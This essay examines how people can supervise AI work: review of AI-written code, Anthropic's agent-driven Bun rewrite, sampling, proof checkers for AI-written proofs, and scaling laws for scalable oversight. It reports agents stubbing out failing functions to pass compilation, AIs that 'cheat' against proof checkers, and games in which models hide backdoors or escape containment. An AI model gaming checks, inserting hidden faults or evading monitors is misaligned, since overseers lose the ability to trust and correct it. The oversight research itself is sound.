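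*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. That difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who apparently run many agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so the agents do not fully explain why it is low.

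When people do review AI-written code, they may examine it closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, both kinds of code went through the same number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging.

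### Adding reviewers

An organization that wants to keep human review can recruit more reviewers, as the management journal *Organization Science* did. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 of the journal's submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions rose by 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and nearly all of the growth came from papers with abstracts that detection software flagged as using AI. Editors rejected 70 per cent of the papers with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44 per cent of those with little or no AI text. About 3 per cent of the first group received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with 12 per cent of the second.

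The journal kept up by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Most of the additional papers were worse than the usual ones, so the editors weren't facing a system more capable than themselves. The journal needed nearly twice as many editors just to handle the volume.

Some reviewers also use AI. More than 30 per cent of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing, and the heavily AI-written ones cover a narrower range of topics, with more about theory and less about data. The editors' decisions don't seem to have changed. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgment, which makes their job even harder.

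Review can also seem manageable until shortly before it breaks down. *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that as reviewers approach full capacity, journals must accept longer delays or lower their standards. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where papers arrive at random and reviewers are busy for a share *u* of their time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of one review. The wait is 4 times as long as a review when reviewers are busy 80 per cent of the time, and 19 times as long when they are busy 95 per cent of the time. Once papers arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows without limit. Doubling the number of editors was enough to handle a 42 per cent rise in submissions, but no journal could recruit enough people to handle a hundredfold rise.

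### Replacing reading with tests

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator and the only engineer supervising the work, had up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once. At their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One person reading at SmartBear's maximum speed would have needed about a working year to read the million or so new lines. Reading everything the agents produced along the way, some 690 million tokens (word fragments), would have taken about 18 years at ordinary reading speed.

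Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on what the program does. The tests work whatever language Bun is written in, so he could use them to check the new code. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, confirmed that the tests were actually running, and read a lot of the new code alongside the original. When the agents went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, when they got the code to compile by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

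He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. That is roughly 750 working days, or almost 70 times the 11 days he spent. If his estimate is right, the human share of the work was at most about 1.5 per cent. The formula's ceiling was very high in this case because tests had taken over most of the checking.

The new version is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is a company's account of its own product. But people are using the new version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

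A translated program is unusually easy to check because the original already defines what it should do. Few business plans or research papers can be tested against such a standard. Mathematics is an exception because software can check formal proofs automatically, which matters now that AI is producing far more proofs than people can referee.

### What a sample can catch

When neither more people nor automatic tests can close the gap, reviewers can check only part of the work. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and one reviewer spends four minutes on each one she checks. In eight hours she checks 120, or 12 per cent. Assume for now that she picks them at random and finds every fault in them.

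If a reviewer checks a random 120 of 1,000 outputs and the same fault occurs in 20 of the 1,000, the chance that she misses every case is about 0.88 to the power of 20, or 8 per cent. She therefore has a 92 per cent chance of catching the fault at least once, after which someone can look for the other cases. But if a fault occurs in only one output, her chance of catching it is 12 per cent, and she would have to review 950 outputs to raise it to 95 per cent.

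A reviewer who checks 120 random outputs a day is about as likely to catch a common fault when the system produces a million outputs a day as when it produces 1,000. If 2 per cent of outputs share the fault, she will find an example on about 91 per cent of days. A poll of a thousand people can represent a large country for the same reason. But her chance of catching a fault that occurs in only one output halves each time the volume doubles, and at 10,000 outputs a day it is only 1.2 per cent.

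Sampling works well for estimating how often an AI system makes ordinary mistakes, which is often all a company needs to know. It works badly for rare and severe faults, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records, because catching the fault the next time it happens is too late.

### Why attention falls as errors grow rarer

The calculation assumed that the reviewer recognises every fault in front of her. People who supervise machines tend to miss faults because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. All the students had the same gauges, but some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it missed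 about 41 per cent of the events, while those without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on cluttered screens, a simplified version of screening luggage. When half the screens contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent. People learn to answer "nothing there" sooner when that answer is nearly always right.

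Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But Wolfe's group found that it persisted in a more realistic luggage task even when people could make corrections. Faults in a legal brief or code are less visible than the targets in these tasks, and reviewers have more time to find them, so the percentages may not carry over.

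If the reviewer in the example missed 30 per cent of the faults she looked at, her chance of catching the repeated fault would fall from 92 to 83 per cent, and her chance of catching the single fault from 12 to about 8 per cent. In this respect, a more reliable AI system is harder to supervise, because a reviewer who finds faults less often has less reason to keep looking. Airport security partially remedies this with software that adds images of fake weapons to some X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. A company could plant faults in AI output too, although each planted fault would use up a review.

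### Ranking work by risk

Reviewers would do much better to choose outputs by risk than at random, even if the risk ranking were mediocre. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, though they didn't test such a rule. In the example, suppose the reviewer spends 100 of her daily reviews on the outputs that a system ranks as riskiest, and that these include 80 per cent of severe faults. Her chance of catching a one-off severe fault, if she recognises it, rises from 12 to about 80 per cent.

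It is hard to know whether the ranking is any good. Suppose she spends her other 20 reviews each day on random outputs from the 900 that the system rates as safe. After 50 working days she has read 1,000 of them. If she has found no severe faults, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the outputs rated safe contain one. But that could still mean nearly three severe faults a day. She could identify a bad ranking fairly quickly, but confirming that a ranking lets very few severe faults through could take years.

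There is little evidence that people already direct their attention this way. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A project that ranked changes by risk would presumably scrutinize their changes more, although these contributors may have been doing easier tasks.

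Ranking code for review also works only if faulty code looks risky. Most of Bun's 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. One line that checked for an error also did some necessary work. Zig ran it in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version users get, so the work was no longer done. A ranking system or a tired engineer could easily have judged that line among the safest in the project. AI reviewers have time to read every line, but that doesn't guarantee they review it well.

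Outputs are usually easier to rank by how much damage they could do than by how likely they are to be wrong. A company can require human approval for every action that deletes customer data or moves more than a certain amount of money, even if the action looks harmless. This works as long as such actions are a small part of what AI does. If companies let AI systems take 1,000 such actions a day, a person who can review 120 a day can again check only 12 per cent.

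## Checking work that nobody fully understands: the case of mathematics

In mathematics, people can sometimes check all of a piece of work instead of a sample, because a small program can test every step of an argument, however long it is and however far its author's ability exceeds theirs. In November 2026, the developers of one such program used it to certify, within a day, a proof that no person had read in full. Mathematics is the best evidence so far that people can check work they can't match, but most intellectual work doesn't meet the conditions that make this possible.

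### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand means trying one prime after another until you reach 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 times 97. The difference in effort grows enormously with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, with computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. Whoever does the multiplication doesn't need to trust the researchers or know their method.

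A correct factorisation confirms a method's result for only one number, though. Alexander Levi, in Kommersant's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, describes a recent claim by Google Research that its AI system Cogentic has found a factoring method that is as fast as the best practical one and provably works on every number. Only a proof could establish that, however many numbers the method factored, and nobody outside Google had checked the proof when Levi wrote.

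Proofs can also be much harder to find than to check. Stepan Nesterov, a Stanford doctoral student, recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each one is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". If there are ten plausible moves at every step, a 100-step proof is one of 10^100 possible sequences, but someone who already has the list needs to check only 100 steps.

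Mathematicians almost always leave out the steps of a proof that a trained reader can fill in, so a referee needs much the same training as the author, and a lot of time. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at a leading journal couldn't certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Hales turned to rewriting the proof so that a computer could check it, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

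### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a small conventional program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows. Most of the recent AI results use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Mathlib, its community library of definitions and theorems.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the formal statement: for any whole numbers *m* and *n*, if each is twice some whole number, then so is *m + n*. The proof must supply a whole number whose double is *m + n*. If *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, that number is *a + b*, and the proof must also justify that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a + b*). Lean treats the statement as a *type*, a description of what a piece of data must look like, and the proof as a program that produces data of that type. Lean then checks the proof by checking that the program has the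 right type, which ordinary programming languages do routinely.

A proof written in Lean can be checked without trusting its source, which may be a person, a search program or a language model that is wrong nine times out of ten. A small core program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each inference. The kernel can also check pieces separately, so strangers can each prove part of a theorem and combine the parts, as Kevin Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. However, Lean lets users leave a gap, marked with the word "sorry", or add their own axioms, so a careful checker also lists everything the finished proof assumes.

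For decades the obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one is called the "de Bruijn factor", and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that it is very large in some fields. AI has made this labour much less of a problem. In September Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

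### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The company released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

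The same day, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It withdrew three a day later because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. The Indian Express reported that by mid-October, OpenAI's repository listed Lean versions of the main results of 300 of the remaining 719. On 26 October the company claimed three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has withheld that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it.

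On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at certain known points and on one line. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had suggested 35 days earlier that the problem might remain unsolved until about 2050. Alpöge chose the general approach and wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. He acknowledged that the proof uses methods he doesn't fully understand.

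One day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified both its statement and its reasoning, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran separate checkers. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading at SmartBear's maximum of 500 lines an hour would need about 17 working years to read the files. Sutherland's additional runs had found no errors where they had finished, but on 22 November some were still going, including a re-check of the complete proof by Lean's own kernel, according to iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

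The original proof was much longer than necessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version by computer the next day. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that outside volunteers had already tried deleting unused code but could remove only about 8 per cent. Sernau's team instead unpacked the definitions into one long argument, merged steps from different files and replaced some parts with new mathematics. Claude wrote all the code. The new version came with no paper, and no mathematician had read it in full.

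Several people are now trying to produce a proof that mathematicians can read. Levi mentions a project on Tao's blog with that aim. Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps, a project called rh-lean-roadmap has published a 1,687-page account, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. AI did much of the writing, and at the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review of either account. (Alpöge's own figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof turned out to be a joke, for which he apologised.)

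The table shows what had happened to each result by early December, except that the manuscript counts are from mid-October.

| Result | What software has checked | What people have checked | What is still only a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Every step of the original and the compact version | The formal statement, and an outline of the argument | That the long written accounts are correct |
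| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | A Lean proof | That the Lean proof and the paper differ | The paper's own argument |
| OpenAI's 719 remaining manuscripts | The main results of 300, by OpenAI's count | An unknown share | The main results of the other 419 |
| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | Nothing made public | A committee of five has the text | The whole result |

Claimed proofs are arriving faster than anyone confirms them. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had solved a 47-year-old problem about whether some computations can't be sped up, and Anthropic conceded that no mathematician had checked its proof. As of 30 November, the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs, according to a count cited by Levi. Running a proof checker takes little human time, but someone first has to write the formal proof and confirm that it states the right theorem.

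The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

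### Does the formal statement say the right thing?

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have been prominent critics of machine-checked proof since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read, teach and simplify its proof and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this with a long, tedious verification of a computer program. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), whose subtitle calls automated proof-solving "the same old dead end", cites their paper. This line of criticism leads to three objections, about specification, regress and utility.

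The specification objection is that a checker can only test a proof against the formal statement it is given. If that statement doesn't express the intended theorem, the checker will certify the wrong theorem. Such mistakes are easy to make in Lean. Mathlib defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, for example, because every function has to return something for every input. Someone who forgets to exclude zero from a theorem about division may write a statement that is false, or true for an irrelevant reason.

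*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes a small case of this. The researchers wrote their main theorem in Lean and checked its definitions and assumptions before letting AI work on the proof. That check led them to revise the theorem. Lean could not have identified the need for this revision, since it has no access to what they intended.

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well protected against this kind of mistake. Its formal statement was written long before the proof existed and had already been published in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). The statement, which fits in a few lines, is that every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even numbers has real part 1/2. (It also excludes the number 1, where the ordinary function is undefined but Lean's must have a value.) Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's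 proof ends in exactly this statement. Sutherland also tested whether he could use it to derive other statements known to be equivalent, which would probably have failed if a definition had been wrong.

The objection is right that people have to judge the statement, but in this case that meant reading a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of 17 million lines. Mathematicians had also agreed for more than a century on what the problem meant. New theories are riskier, because an AI system may write the definitions as well as the proof. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) discusses the gap between what people meant and what they formalised, and notes that agents now produce formal work too large for any one person to read and check in full.

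Some mathematicians already divide the work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions, read the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main formal definitions and statements, focusing on what Lean couldn't check.

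### Who checks the checker?

One objection to relying on a proof checker is that it is itself software, so somebody has to check it, and then check whatever they used to do that. Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual remedy, which is to rewrite the kernel in other programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The Riemann proof passed several such checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checks used a plain export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

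This makes the regress much less worrying but doesn't end it. The proofs about con-leche need a checker too, and all these programs implement the same logic, so they would share any flaw in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but a mistake in the definitions would also make it wrong.

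Independent checkers are most reassuring when errors are accidental. If each of three checkers had a 1 per cent chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. But an AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept may find a flaw that all three share. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao said that AIs given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it. *The Industrialization of Noise* cites a May 2026 report by Juliet Meza on attacks that add to the software a Lean proof depends on. According to the report's title, AI reviewers mostly miss these attacks.

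Proofs labelled "verified in Lean" can also require different amounts of trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) states openly that it runs its largest computations outside the kernel, so readers must also trust Lean's compiler and interpreter, and that it takes two published results as axioms. The Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also survived a rewrite that removed more than 99 per cent of its lines and replaced some of its arguments, which would be surprising if it had exploited a bug.

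The realistic alternative is human refereeing, which is much less reliable for a proof of this size. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that he suspects problems even in some famous, closely studied proofs. The regress objection shows that we can't be certain, but it is little reason to prefer human referees to several checkers when the question is only whether the steps follow.

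### What a proof nobody understands is good for

The utility objection is the strongest. Its proponents question what anyone has gained, even if the theorem is true. David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In September, 24 Fields medallists made a similar argument in an open letter, describing solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for insight, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

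Tao, who signed the letter, developed the point in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He compared famous open problems to lighthouses, which help explorers steer but are not places anyone needs to reach. Mathematicians learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final answer, he argued, so an AI system that goes straight to the answer may keep them from finding ideas along the way. "Further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful", he said. Tao was describing a risk, and it is too early to tell how much exploration AI will displace.

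A month before Alpöge's announcement, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argued that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not have the same value as one mathematicians could understand, because they wanted the hypothesis proved largely for the techniques a proof would bring. When the announced proof appeared, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

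But knowing that a theorem is true is already useful. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis holds, and their conclusions no longer depend on that assumption. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had made his own work easier, even though he isn't sure that anyone understands the proof. His comments appeared in a Financial Times report. AiF's summary of the report also quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, who said that mathematics was about building structures and understanding them.

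A certified proof is also a good starting point for understanding. People can cut or rearrange it freely, because the checker will catch any change that breaks the logic. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes, in its conclusion, between formalising a proof to make every step clear and writing code that only verifies the final statement. The Riemann proof began as code that only verified the final statement, but within two weeks it was shorter and had an outline.

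Lean can't check the explanations, though. When an AI system writes a thousand pages on why the theorem holds, the text may be wrong or may describe a different argument from the certified one, as happened with Navier–Stokes. People therefore still have to review the explanation like any other long AI-written document, and the certificate may make readers more inclined to believe it.

A checker also can't distinguish an important theorem from a dull one. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. An AI could prove that the square of any multiple of two is divisible by four, then that the square of any multiple of three is divisible by nine, and so on forever, and every proof would pass. Certification is enough for deciding whether to accept a theorem, but people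 deciding what AI should work on next need some idea of why results are true and which ones lead to further results. Losing that understanding therefore threatens people's ability to direct AI more than their ability to check its work.

### How far the method reaches

A proof checker is useful wherever people can write a complete specification, as they can for some software. A compiler, for instance, must translate a program without changing what it does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs. A development version of CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof, was the only compiler in which they found no wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time. More recently, according to the Ethereum Foundation, developers used Lean to verify the core of a virtual processor against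 the official specification of RISC-V, a standard set of chip instructions.

Even in these cases, a proof guarantees only what the specification covers. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, and most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code or relied on a mistaken assumption about it. Most commercial software has no complete specification, because nobody has written down exactly what "easy to use" or "handles refunds sensibly" means.

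Medicine is even harder, because proving that a drug is the best choice for a particular patient would require axioms that describe how her body will respond, and no one has a complete set. A proof from a simplified model would show only that the recommendation follows from the model. If the model left out her kidney disease, the drug could kill her even though the proof was valid. Doctors learn from outcomes instead, but these arrive later than a kernel's result and are much harder to interpret.

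Economic policy has the same difficulty with models, and people also disagree about what a policy should achieve. To specify a good tax system, they would first have to settle how much growth is worth how much equality, which is most of the political argument. In research strategy, it may take a decade to learn whether a project was a wise choice, and even then nobody will know what the alternatives would have produced. Software can still check parts of all this work, such as the arithmetic of a dose or whether two clauses in a tax code conflict, but people have to check the parts that depend on judgment.

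Checkable answers also make AI easier to train, since a system can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* closely links AI systems' ability to whether a question has an easily measured correct answer. If that's right, AI will pull furthest ahead of people in the fields where people can best check its work. Understanding AI says the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend much beyond mathematics and code, but that nobody knows. If it does extend to medicine or policy, people will face systems they can't match in fields that have no proof checker.

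## How large a capability gap supervision can survive

Where no proof checker exists, a supervisor has to judge a more capable system's work in some other way, and that will stop working once the difference in ability is large enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this limit. They had AI models of different ability supervise one another in four games, recorded how often the supervisor won, and estimated how often it would win over larger gaps. No people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about human supervisors. The mathematical model used for the estimates is more useful, because it shows which features of a task let a weaker supervisor succeed.

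### Supervision as a rated contest

Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give both sides Elo scores, like chess players. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the rating of the overseer ("Guard" in the paper) and E_H is the rating of the overseen system ("Houdini"). With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24 per cent of the time if it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent if it is 400 points behind.

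A model can be good at conversation and poor at supervision, so each model needs more than one rating. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Their 14 models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama, at 1,103 points, to a version of GPT-4o, at 1,377. The formula predicts that voters would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 83 per cent of the time. Each model then played each game as both overseer and overseen system, and received a separate task rating for each role.

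General ability affects the task ratings in a simple way in this model. Below some level, *g1*, a player is too weak to play properly, and its task rating stays at a minimum. Above a higher level, *g2*, it already plays as well as the game allows, and extra ability adds nothing. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

task rating = minimum rating + slope × (general ability − g1)

The test of this used a game called Counting to 21, in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21 and whoever takes the last one wins. The winning method is to leave the opponent a multiple of five tokens every turn. The weakest models all played about equally badly, those in the middle played better the greater their general ability, and those that had found the method couldn't improve.

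Once the overseen system reaches its upper plateau on a task, where its skill stops improving, it can become far more intelligent without becoming any harder to supervise on that task. Formal proof checking is similar, because a checker applies the same rules to every proof, however clever. A plateau can also put the overseer at a disadvantage if the overseer's skill levels off first.

### Results from the four games

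The table shows how each game works and how often supervision succeeds when the overseen system is 400 general points ahead.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains from more general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two systems argue for opposite ones | The overseer only | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who in the group is secretly on the other side | Both, but overseers gain more | 13.5% |
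| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a short program contains a hidden fault | Both, but the overseen system gains more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated scenario | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

Overseers had by far the highest success rate in Debate, but it was only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% they would get by guessing. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. Engels and colleagues also used only 80 questions for Debate, 20 from each of four collections. More able judges did better on three of the collections, but not noticeably better on the fourth.

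In Backdoor Code, more capable systems won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to run and pass the ordinary tests. Among programs that passed, those from more capable systems were no harder to identify as faulty. This suggests that the more capable systems were better at programming but not at getting past a reviewer. The faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

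Wargames has the lowest success rate even though extra ability mostly helps the overseer. This can happen because the slopes measure how a contest changes as models improve, while the success rate at any moment also depends on where each side started. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every scenario and decided who won, so the starting advantage may partly reflect the kinds of stories that model treats as plausible.

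### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

Suppose an overseer is 400 general points behind the system it supervises and wins half of their contests. Developers then improve both models by 400 general points, which leaves the general gap unchanged. If each general point adds one task point for the system but only half a task point for the overseer, the system gains 400 task points and the overseer gains 200. The overseer's chance of winning falls to 24 per cent, and after a second round of the same improvements it falls to 9 per cent. If the overseer instead gained one task point per general point and the system gained half, the overseer's chance would rise to 76 per cent after the first round and 91 per cent after the second.

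A constant capability gap can become safer or more dangerous over time, depending on whether extra ability helps the overseer or the overseen system more. Supervision lasts in tasks where the overseer benefits more. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for such tasks, preferably ones where the overseer also starts with an advantage.

But the calculation assumes that the overseer also improves, and people will improve very little by the mid-2030s. If a human overseer's ability stays fixed, only the overseen system's slope matters. When that slope is flat, as it was for the debaters, the person's chances stay the same however capable the AI becomes. When it is steep, the person falls behind as the AI improves. This happens even in a game like Mafia, where the overseer's slope is steeper still, because a steep slope helps only an overseer who is becoming more capable.

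### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight is meant to get around this. People need to supervise only the first AI system, which is just slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, that system supervises a more capable one, and so on.

The model can be used to calculate when a chain helps. Let *D* be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the system at the top of the chain, let *T* be the difference in their task ratings, and let both slopes be 1. An overseen system with the same general ability as the first overseer would be rated *D* points below the top system on the task. If *T* is smaller than *D*, the overseer would outscore that system by *D − T* points. This is the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage over a system of equal general ability.

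Now split the chain into *n* equal steps. At each step the overseen system is *D/n* general points ahead of its overseer, which uses up *D/n* points of the head start. Because the slopes are equal, the head start is the same all the way up. The overseen system's task rating is therefore *T − D + D/n* points above its overseer's at every step, and the overseer leads whenever that number is negative. The whole chain works only if every step does, so the chances multiply:

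chance that the chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((T − D + D/n)/400))]^n

| Number of steps | General gap 500, task gap 300 | General gap 1,000, task gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% |
| 6 | 8% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 92% |

When the general gap is 500 points and the task gap is 300, the overseer's head start is 200 points. A single overseer is 300 points behind on the task and succeeds 15 per cent of the time. In a chain of two, each step covers a general gap of 250 points, so each overseer is still 50 points behind on the task. Each succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and both succeed 18 per cent of the time. Even with tiny steps, no overseer could be more than 200 points ahead, which limits its chance of success to 76 per cent. A long chain is therefore very unlikely to succeed at every step.

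When the general gap is 1,000 points and the task gap is zero, the overseer has a head start of 1,000 points. Crossing the general gap in one step cancels that head start and leaves the two sides even. If the gap is split into six steps of about 167 points, each overseer is still 833 points ahead and succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, so all six steps succeed 95 per cent of the time.

The larger general gap is far easier to supervise across. If an overseer is equal at a task to a system 1,000 general points ahead of it, the task must favour overseers heavily, and that advantage applies again at each step of the chain.

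Engels and colleagues prove that with a very large head start, the best step is about 174 points, whatever the total gap. They also prove that with no head start, a single step is best, because each extra step adds a contest that the overseer will probably lose. For example, if the general and task gaps are both 500 points, one step succeeds 5 per cent of the time and two steps succeed 4 per cent of the time.

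The success rates reported for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so changing that number would not raise the 9.4 per cent in Wargames. An online summary of the work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that success falls to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, except in Debate, where guessing keeps it near 50 per cent.

### What the games leave out

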